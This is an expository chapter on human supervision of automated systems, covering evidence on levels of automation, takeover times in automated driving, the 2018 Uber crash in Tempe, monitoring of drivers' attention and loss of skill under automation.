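The plant whose resin reactor has slowly clogging pipes could install software that monitors the cooling valve and predicts when it will be fully open. In one design, the software displays the prediction, and the operator decides whether to cut the feed and by how much. In the other, the software uses the same prediction to cut the feed itself and logs the change.

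The automatic design is better while everything works, because it responds within seconds, even at four in the morning, and can act on all eight reactors at once. With the advisory design, a reactor has to wait until the operator has time for it.

Suppose the software crashes after six hours of clogging. The operator with the advisory design loses only the forecast, and still knows why the feed is at 70% of normal because they set it there. The operator with the automatic design finds the reactor running at an unusual feed rate, may not have read the log, and hasn't chosen a feed rate for months. The cooling can no longer remove enough heat at the normal feed rate, so the obvious correction of returning to it would be a mistake.

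Experiments that divide one task in different ways give some support to this account. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew a simulated attack mission by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots steered worst by hand, but they responded faster to a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

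In driving, adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance, but the driver still has to steer and watch the road. A highly automated car also steers, so the driver can look elsewhere. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of studies on these systems, drivers who took up other tasks lost situation awareness with both, compared with manual driving. The main difference is that the highly automated car makes it easier to take up other tasks.

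### The meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured different things in different units, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting a difference only if it was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern.

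| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | How the experiments divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better with more automation, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no difference, 1 better |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no difference, 2 better |

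Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the more automated of two designs does better in routine operation about three times in four, so that gain is solid. The fall in performance after a breakdown is smaller and is based on nine experiments. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found no middle level of automation that helps without drawbacks, although earlier researchers had hoped for one. They did find an apparent boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses the action. In the six experiments that crossed it, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They recommended that people keep some part in deciding and acting where taking over matters.

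The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the value of −0.90 suggests. The published figures show that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, which also produced the space-capsule simulation described in the last section. The ranking method also treats every non-significant difference as no difference, so it may have missed real effects, in either direction, in small experiments.

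A designer still has to weigh the production time that the automatic design saves in normal operation against the extra time lost when the software fails. Suppose that the automatic design saves five minutes on each of 400 feed adjustments a year, and that each software failure loses 600 more minutes than it would with the advisory design.

benefit: 400 × 5 = 2,000 minutes a year

break-even: 2,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 3.3 failures a year

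The automatic design is clearly better with one failure a year and clearly worse with five. The 600-minute figure is hard to know in advance, and a plant can estimate it only by making the software fail in a simulator and watching what operators do. If a failure could injure someone, lost minutes are the wrong measure for comparing the designs.

### The dispute over control rooms

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews carried out test procedures with a computerised system that did none of the steps at the lowest level of automation and more at each higher level. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how crews handled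 a fault.

This was one of four control-room studies that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had reanalysed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming situation awareness or the response to failures, but most participants were engineers who worked alone and were free to ignore the system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts found 17 probable cases in the records where the crew had lost track of what the plant was doing, but the expected drop in performance did not appear.

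The remaining study creates the most difficulty for anyone who wants to apply levels of automation to a real plant. Experts had labelled six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the labels by counting which controllers, safety systems and automatic sequences were active and for how long, but they could justify almost any ranking by changing how they counted.

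Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the automation never failed. In the experiment, a plant valve didn't close, but the procedure system kept working. A better procedure system ought to help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the system itself fails. They also objected that the awareness questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

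Another objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during failures. With about eight crews in each order of conditions, it might also have missed a moderate effect. The operators reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the question most directly.

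In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered their critics' five objections, accused the critics of misrepresenting one point, and maintained that nobody has shown the lumberjack effect in complex work.

The objection about what failed seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. The control-room experiment is decent evidence that automating a procedure does not by itself make trained crews worse at handling plant faults, but it is weak evidence about crews whose automation has failed. A designer needs to know about both situations, and there is hardly any data on how professionals perform in the second. The critics themselves call the application to real work an open issue.

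Several differences between laboratory and field could explain the conflicting results. Participants in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments were students, usually with a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that two of the other four experiments used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a task that only partly matched it. The third, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of any kind. The fourth, with airline pilots, found better routine performance but has no result for taking over from the automation.

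Laboratory failures also differ from real ones. Laboratory automation usually fails often enough for researchers to collect data, and at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Real systems fail in particular conditions, and an experienced operator learns to expect trouble when the feed is cold or a sensor has just come back from repair. Real failures can be harder to recognise, though. A faulty sensor may feed wrong data to automation that then works as designed, so the operator sees the machine behave oddly but gets no alarm. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experiments had mostly neglected failures of this kind.

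People who run complex systems have also found the scale hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US working group which reported that several airlines began with rigid levels for cockpit automation, then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, and the combinations don't fall into ordered levels. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes.

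The stages are probably more useful to a designer than the numbered levels, because the designer can ask, for each stage the machine takes over, what the operator would need to know and do if the machine stopped, and when they last did that work. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens also argued that transparency, or showing people what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm from failures by supporting situation awareness. In the resin plant, the screen might show "feed cut to 70% at 02:10 because cooling valve is 85% open".

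### Handing work back on purpose

In adaptive automation, tasks move between person and machine during the job. They can move on a schedule, such as ten minutes of manual control every hour. The machine can also take over tasks when the person is busy and return them when it is quiet. Or the person can choose when tasks move, as a pilot does by switching off the autopilot. Researchers often call this last arrangement adaptable automation.

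The evidence for manual periods comes from the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. As in the 1993 complacency experiment, software watched the gauges while participants did the steering and fuel tasks, this time in three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before the software resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over, and a control group never did.

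All the groups detected few of the software's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had received the task back detected significantly more failures over the remaining 40 minutes. Returning the task only to the poor monitors also worked, so a plant may not have to interrupt everybody.

The experiment does not show that ten minutes of manual control a day will keep an operator alert for years, because it lasted only 90 minutes and the software failed many times. But a manual period takes little time, and it may help operators keep the manual skills that Bainbridge worried would fade, as well as help them monitor. An operator with eight reactors can run a different one by hand for ten minutes each hour and cover all eight in one shift. The plant should do this when the process is stable and the controller is ready to take back control, and it should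 accept slightly less even batches.

Moving tasks between person and machine according to workload is harder to get right, because the machine has to take over the part of the work that is overloading the person. In one simulation, 60 students drove a ground robot along a route, looked for armed people on its camera and watched a map for changes. The two watching tasks kept their eyes busy, and the driving was easy. About half the students got a sound when the map changed, and the others got a robot that drove itself. The students with the sound performed better. When the help came on only during busy periods, it lowered workload for students with the sound and raised it for those with the self-driving robot. Not having to drive helped them little because driving was easy, and they had to keep track of whether they or the robot was driving.

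Letting the person decide when to hand a task to the machine avoids some of these surprises, but it only works if people do so. Reviews of cockpit automation have found little evidence that operators hand over tasks when their workload is high, which is when a designer would expect it. Deciding to hand over a task and checking that the machine has taken it add to that workload. A sensible compromise is for the machine to offer to take a specific task and for the person to accept by pressing one key.

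### Too little work and too much

The same job can fail because the supervisor has too much or too little to do. When there is too much, requests queue and people drop tasks or rush them. When there is too little, their attention drifts and they are slow to respond when something happens. Adding automation can simply replace one problem with the other.

Mary Cummings and colleagues studied underload in an experiment published in 2013. Volunteers spent four hours supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles that mostly planned their own work. The volunteers had to respond only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted for almost half the time.

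The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for nearly a third of it, and four of the five best were distracted for more than a third. The second best repeatedly looked away, then back for long enough to help the software when needed. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction in a boring job if they switch attention efficiently.

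This is useful for a job where the supervisor's contribution can wait a few minutes, as it could here, but it would be dangerous to apply to a driver or to the operator with 8 seconds to close a valve. In slower jobs, banning phones and books may achieve less than a reliable signal that calls the supervisor back and a habit of checking every machine at fixed intervals.

Two experiments with the same drone simulator show both kinds of failure. In the demanding version, people became less accurate at judging surveillance pictures, left more of them unprocessed and made less use of the automation that could have helped them. In the easy version, 131 students worked for two hours, each supervising four drones and doing about two small tasks a minute. The main tasks were counting symbols on a picture and checking whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from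 friendly ones. The software was right 87% of the time for half the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

The students rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with the better software and 40 with the worse, well below what people usually report in vigilance experiments. Their engagement still dropped sharply. With the worse software, their accuracy on the tank pictures held up for roughly the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. They also left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes. The decline came later than the usual vigilance decrement, perhaps because the students had several things to do.

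The researchers expected tired people to rely on the software more. On the tank pictures, participants relied on it less as time went on, even when it was right 87% of the time. One possible explanation is that judging the software's advice is an extra task, and tired people drop it. So a long, dull shift doesn't always lead to automation bias, and a manager who checks only whether supervisors are approving the software's advice without checking it would miss one who has started ignoring good advice.

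Work that matters seems to hold attention better than work added to fill time. In one drone experiment, people who only had to report threats detected fewer as the session went on. The decline disappeared in a follow-up where people could also destroy the threats they found. People can also improve a system's results. In a simulation by Cummings's group, a team of five unmanned vehicles found over 20% more targets when a person could adjust the software's plans than when the software planned alone. Other work by the group suggests that people who intervene too often make such a system worse, so the operator needs some way to see whether the last change helped.

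The evidence on workload in partially automated cars is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of workload under partial automation, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. So a designer can't infer a supervisor's workload from the degree of automation and has to measure it.

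### How many machines one person can supervise

Much of the pressure to automate is financial. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation in new reactors. The savings often come from having one person look after many machines, which raises the question of how many that person can supervise. Anyone running several AI agents at once faces the same question.

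Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people work with robots, gave the simplest calculation in 2003. Neglect time is how long a machine can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. The number of machines one person can handle, which they called fan-out, is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each machine runs unattended for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10 machines. While the supervisor attends to one, the other nine are running.

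This works only if the machines take turns perfectly. Real machines ask for help at irregular times. Suppose that running times and helping times both vary at random around the same averages (short ones common, long ones occasional) and that the supervisor helps one machine at a time. With N machines, the chance that k of them need the supervisor at a given moment is proportional to

N! ÷ (N − k)! × (2 ÷ 18)^k

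The supervisor's busy time and the average wait follow from this.

| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 20% | 0.4 minutes |
| 6 | 56% | 48% | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 78% | 4.0 minutes |

With ten machines, the supervisor is already busy when almost four in five requests arrive, and the average wait is twice as long as the time spent helping. The supervisor also has no time for breaks, learning or watching machines that haven't sent a request.

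In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell included waiting time in the calculation, adding it to the interaction time. They counted three sources of waiting: the time the supervisor takes to work out what is going on with a machine after dealing with another, the time a machine spends in the queue, and the time before the supervisor notices that a machine needs attention.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

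If machines in the example wait 4 minutes in the queue, the number one supervisor can handle drops from ten to 18 ÷ 6 + 1 = 4. But four machines would not produce a 4-minute wait, so the calculation has to use the wait expected for the number of machines being considered. With six machines, the average wait is 1.4 minutes and 18 ÷ 3.4 + 1 is about 6.3, so the formula still allows six. If machines also stand idle for 2 minutes before the supervisor notices them, the result falls to between four and five.

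In simulations of drone control, accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%, mostly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even when operators only had to handle exceptions, waiting time cut the number by 36%. More automation removes much of the queue, but operators still have to notice the exceptions.

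The formula is deliberately cautious, to keep machines from standing idle. It adds a machine's waiting time to the interaction time, even though a waiting machine doesn't occupy the supervisor, so it understates how many machines one person has time to handle. Designers often do better to start from the longest wait the machine can tolerate. A drone that can circle safely for ten minutes can wait four, but the reactor that overflows in 8 seconds can't wait at all. In the table, one request in five has to wait even when the supervisor has only three machines.

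Driverless taxis are the largest current test of these calculations. The car does the driving, and remote assistants generally answer its questions, such as whether it may pass a blocked lane. In 2023 the US company Cruise said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time in cities. By the simple formula, one person could then support 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise employed about one assistant for every 15 to 20. Waymo, the largest US operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. If every car were on the road, each could use at most 1.4 minutes of an assistant's time per hour on average.

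These ratios are possible because a stopped taxi is usually safe and any assistant can take a request from any car, so no car has to wait for a particular person. A pool of 70 people handles irregular requests much better than 70 people with 43 cars each. But requests don't always come independently. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark junctions at once. Waymo reported that the backlog delayed its responses and added to congestion. An average ratio doesn't show such peaks, so a company has to staff for the worst hour it is willing to handle, or give the cars a safe way to get out of the road without help.

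## Taking back control when the machine fails

A stopped driverless taxi can usually wait for a remote assistant, but a car at motorway speed keeps moving while its driver works out what has gone wrong, and a reactor keeps heating. Someone who has been watching a task generally takes it over less well than someone who has been doing it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it has two main causes. Watchers know less about the current state of the task, and over months or years they can lose the skill to do it.

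### Knowing less about the situation

Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, treats the three parts of situation awareness as levels: seeing the facts, understanding them and predicting what comes next. When software has cut the resin reactor's feed because of the clogging pipes, an operator at only the first level sees a feed at 70% of normal and may well turn it back up. One at the second level knows the cooling can't handle a full feed, and one at the third expects that restoring the full feed will raise the temperature.

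Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people choose routes in a simulated navigation task with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Depending on the condition, the system gave no help, gave advice, acted once people agreed, acted unless they objected, or decided and acted on its own. Then the system failed, and everyone had to choose routes unaided.

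People who had worked with the fully automatic system took longer to decide after it failed than people who had been making the decisions all along. They also understood the situation less well, although they had noticed the basic facts about equally well. The loss was smaller where people had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had been receiving the information passively instead of working with it.

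This explanation fits the finding that people saw the facts but missed their meaning, though the experiment did not observe their thinking directly. The experiment may also understate the problem, because its participants could hardly miss the failure, whereas a plant operator may first have to notice it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later study of a simulated control task, similarly found that operators recovered from failures better when they still had a part in carrying out the actions.

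### Surprises from the machine's mode

An attentive operator can still wrongly predict what a machine will do, because many machines have modes, which are settings that change how they respond. In 1983 Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. According to Barshi's *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024), one likely cause was that the pilots believed their autopilot was in navigation mode, which follows the planned route, when it was still in heading mode, which holds a compass direction.

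Another suspected case is the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. According to Endsley, the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The same cockpit control set both, depending on the mode. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees is a descent of less than 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have come down about four times as fast as the crew intended.

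More attention to the aircraft's position might have revealed either mistake, but a pilot who believes the wrong mode is active has little reason to look. Barshi wants machines to display their current state, the change they are about to make, and any condition that is preventing that change. The last is probably the most useful, because a message such as "navigation mode has not engaged" alerts a pilot who has forgotten that the display should no longer read "heading mode".

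Barshi also advises operators to keep up a "proper paranoia" about reliable machines. This seems to be the weaker half of his advice, since telling Mackworth's observers to be on high alert helped them little.

### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a car is driving itself at 110 km/h while its driver reads a message. The car sounds a warning seven seconds before it would reach a broken-down car.

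| Seconds after the warning | Step | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Noticing: the driver looks up from the phone | 183 m |
| 2.0 | Understanding: the driver sees that the car ahead isn't moving | 153 m |
| 3.0 | Deciding: the mirror shows a lorry in the next lane, so the driver chooses to brake | 122 m |
| 3.5 | Acting: the driver brakes hard | 107 m |
| 7.3 | Stabilising: the car comes to rest in its lane | 48 m |

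This driver could have started braking as late as 5.1 seconds after the warning and still stopped in time, because hard braking stops the car in about 58 metres. A driver who starts braking 6.5 seconds after the warning hits the broken-down car at about 94 km/h.

The steps overlap. Drivers often put their hands back on the wheel by reflex, before they understand why. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, report that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations. A car that treats a touch on the wheel as a completed takeover could therefore hand control to someone who is still at the noticing stage. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees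 or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

Even that leaves out stabilising the vehicle. A driver who takes over quickly may still do it badly, by braking too hard and being hit from behind, or by swerving and overcorrecting.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The shortest came from drivers braking for an obvious red stop sign, and the longest from drivers whose car gave them a 60-second countdown. Drivers use some of the time they have, so takeover time partly reflects how urgent they think the situation is.

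Comparisons within the same experiments show what else matters:

| Difference between conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds longer |
| A long warning instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 seconds shorter (few studies) |

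Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They also found that takeover times varied much more in conditions where the average was longer, so whatever slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers even more.

Most of these studies used urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without time pressure, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six people drove a simulator and either watched the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an article in the magazine *Eureka*, reports that times in the experiment ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry, so the longest time shows how long a car may have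 to wait for an ordinary handover, not how long a driver needs in an emergency.

For drivers, as for the resin operator with the stuck valve, a warning set to the average time is too short. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times follow a log-normal curve with this mean and spread, which allows for more very slow responses than a bell curve does, about four drivers in ten would still not have control when a 3.6-second warning ran out. Longer warnings give these results:

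| Length of warning | Drivers who have not taken control when it ends | Drivers who take control with less than 4 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 5% | 56% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 9% |
| 15 seconds | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The last column is there because drivers need time to manoeuvre after taking control. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, 4 seconds was the shortest time left after takeover that kept collisions to the rate the researchers had set. If a fleet of cars handed control to drivers 1,000 times a day, about 50 drivers a day would still not have control when a 7-second warning ended, and you could not tell this from the average takeover time. The 7-second row is probably too pessimistic, since people hurry when they have less time, but hurried takeovers also tend to be worse.

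Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds of warning. Recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the warning grows beyond the time a driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long, because a driver who sees no hazard may take the request to take over for a false alarm. They suggest that the car should predict how long the particular driver will take in the particular situation and add a margin. That prediction is difficult, and the evidence for judging a driver's mental state from sensors is still preliminary.

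Average times also leave out the people who never take over. In a 1999 simulator experiment by Dick de Waard and colleagues, an automated car failed once to keep a safe distance, and about half the drivers did not take back control. They had no warning and had to notice the failure themselves. Averaging only the other half's response times could give a reassuring figure. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers in their meta-analysis could have been much slower than the averages, and that collisions come from the outliers.

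### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the trip from the car's records and cameras.

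Uber required the operator to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber banned phones in its test cars. The operator had completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in automated mode.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity.

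| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
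| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe. The engineers were relying on the operator to brake hard in that case.

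The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. They said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. They also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency; the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

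The vigilance decrement only partly explains the operator's part in this. She chose to watch a show, knowing it was against the rules. But Uber had good reason to expect that operators would break this rule. Over about ten months, its managers had caught 18 of them using phones, although they rarely looked at the video from the in-car cameras and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Five months before the crash, Uber had also moved from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second operator had been another person watching, whose presence reminded the first to pay attention.

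The design also gave the operator no useful help. Even if the alert had sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first predicted a collision, it would have come too late for the average driver in Zhang's urgent scenarios, who needed about 2.3 seconds to respond. Only an operator who had already seen the pedestrian could have prevented the crash.

Uber's Volvo came with emergency braking that did not need an attentive driver, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking on and no response from the driver. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the car also avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably in a British test centre's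 trials.

The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The investigation's findings suggest that Uber shared more of the responsibility than this outcome reflects, because Uber could have taken nearly every measure that would have worked without the operator's perfect attention.

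### Cameras and attention reminders

After the crash, Uber fitted cameras that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in the car. Ordinary cars with partial automation have had some form of attention monitoring for longer, though much of it has been indirect. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven carmakers' systems from around 2017. Most inferred attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only General Motors used a driver-facing camera. Tesla's warnings escalated in five steps over about 37 seconds after the first message, during which a car at 110 km/h would travel more than a kilometre.

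Drivers can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for about a month. In just over 12,000 miles with the system on, they set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. As the weeks passed, they got better at responding before the warnings escalated, but they also did more unrelated things and looked away more around the time of each warning. That year the institute also rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they guarded against inattention and misuse, and gave 11 of them its lowest rating.

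It is harder to look away undetected when a camera tracks the driver's eyes, but the length of look the system allows still matters. European Union rules now require new cars to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, and above 50 km/h the limit is 3.5 seconds. The Tempe operator's last look down began about 6 seconds before impact, so such a warning would have sounded with about 2.5 seconds left. On the investigators' figures, full braking about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car short of the pedestrian. The operator would therefore have had about half a second to look up, understand and brake in time to stop, though later braking would still have reduced the speed of impact.

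A 2-second limit would have given her about 2 seconds to respond instead. It would also have caught more of her earlier looks. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and only seven of those looks lasted 3 seconds or more. But the alarm would also go off for many harmless glances, including the ones her job required her to make at the tablet. Drivers who hear it all day may come to treat it like any other alarm that is usually false.

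Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to take over. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested 106 people on a track in cars whose automation was highly reliable but needed supervision. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. In the experiments that tested these measures, 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

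Monitoring the driver can solve the problem of someone watching television, as happened in Tempe. It does less for a driver who is watching the road but trusts the car. That driver needs to have seen the car fail, or to know precisely what it can't do.

### Losing the skill

A driver who looks up in time may still be out of practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's worry about fading skills by having 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the pilots while they flew and asked what they were thinking about.

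The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

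This differs from Bainbridge's example of the operator who makes the process swing back and forth. It suggests that thoroughly learned hand skills may last longer than the habit of keeping a picture of the situation in mind. However, the study was small and the researchers had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so it shows which skills were weak but only suggests that automation weakened them.

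A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, followed four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The system marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only examinations that doctors did without the AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

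| | Examinations without AI | Found at least one adenoma | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The difference is 6 percentage points, or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

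The study is weaker evidence about the cause. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. The clinics were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 before, and hurried doctors may find less. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the earlier rate. Since such systems usually raise detection, something besides lost skill may have changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, and doctors used to the AI's markers may have been searching less actively without them. A short period of unaided work might reverse this, but the study did not test that.

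### Choosing how to prepare for a failure

Designers can help the supervisor take over when the machine fails, or design the system so that nobody has to. Cabrall and colleagues found that around 70% of the influential studies they surveyed recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking, while fewer than 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role. Researchers who study supervision may be inclined to improve it rather than eliminate it, but designers don't have to share that preference.

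| Choice | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Limits that the machine can foresee | Gives no help with sudden faults |
| Automatic safe stop | Processes that can stop safely on a clear trigger | False stops, and places where stopping is dangerous |
| Display of the machine's state | Faults that develop over minutes or hours | Useless if nobody looks or there is no time to |
| Scheduled manual work | Tasks that people can do safely by hand | Gives practice mostly in normal conditions |
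| Simulator practice | Rare and dangerous failures | Teaches only the failures it includes |

How early a warning can come depends on how far ahead the machine can detect trouble. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, which a car at 110 km/h covers in 5.9 seconds. At that speed, no warning based on that radar could give a driver 7 seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle. A car with a map can detect minutes ahead that it is approaching the end of the mapped road. Early warnings therefore work well for planned handovers but poorly for unexpected problems.

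The machine needs to stop automatically when a surprise leaves less time than the slowest people take to respond. The usual objection is that it will stop for things that aren't there, which is why Uber delayed braking. That risk is a reason to measure false stops before deciding whether to use an automatic stop. When Uber removed the delay after the crash, it reported no rise in unnecessary hard braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, though, and the result might not hold at 45. On a motorway, slowing down or pulling over may be safer than stopping in a lane.

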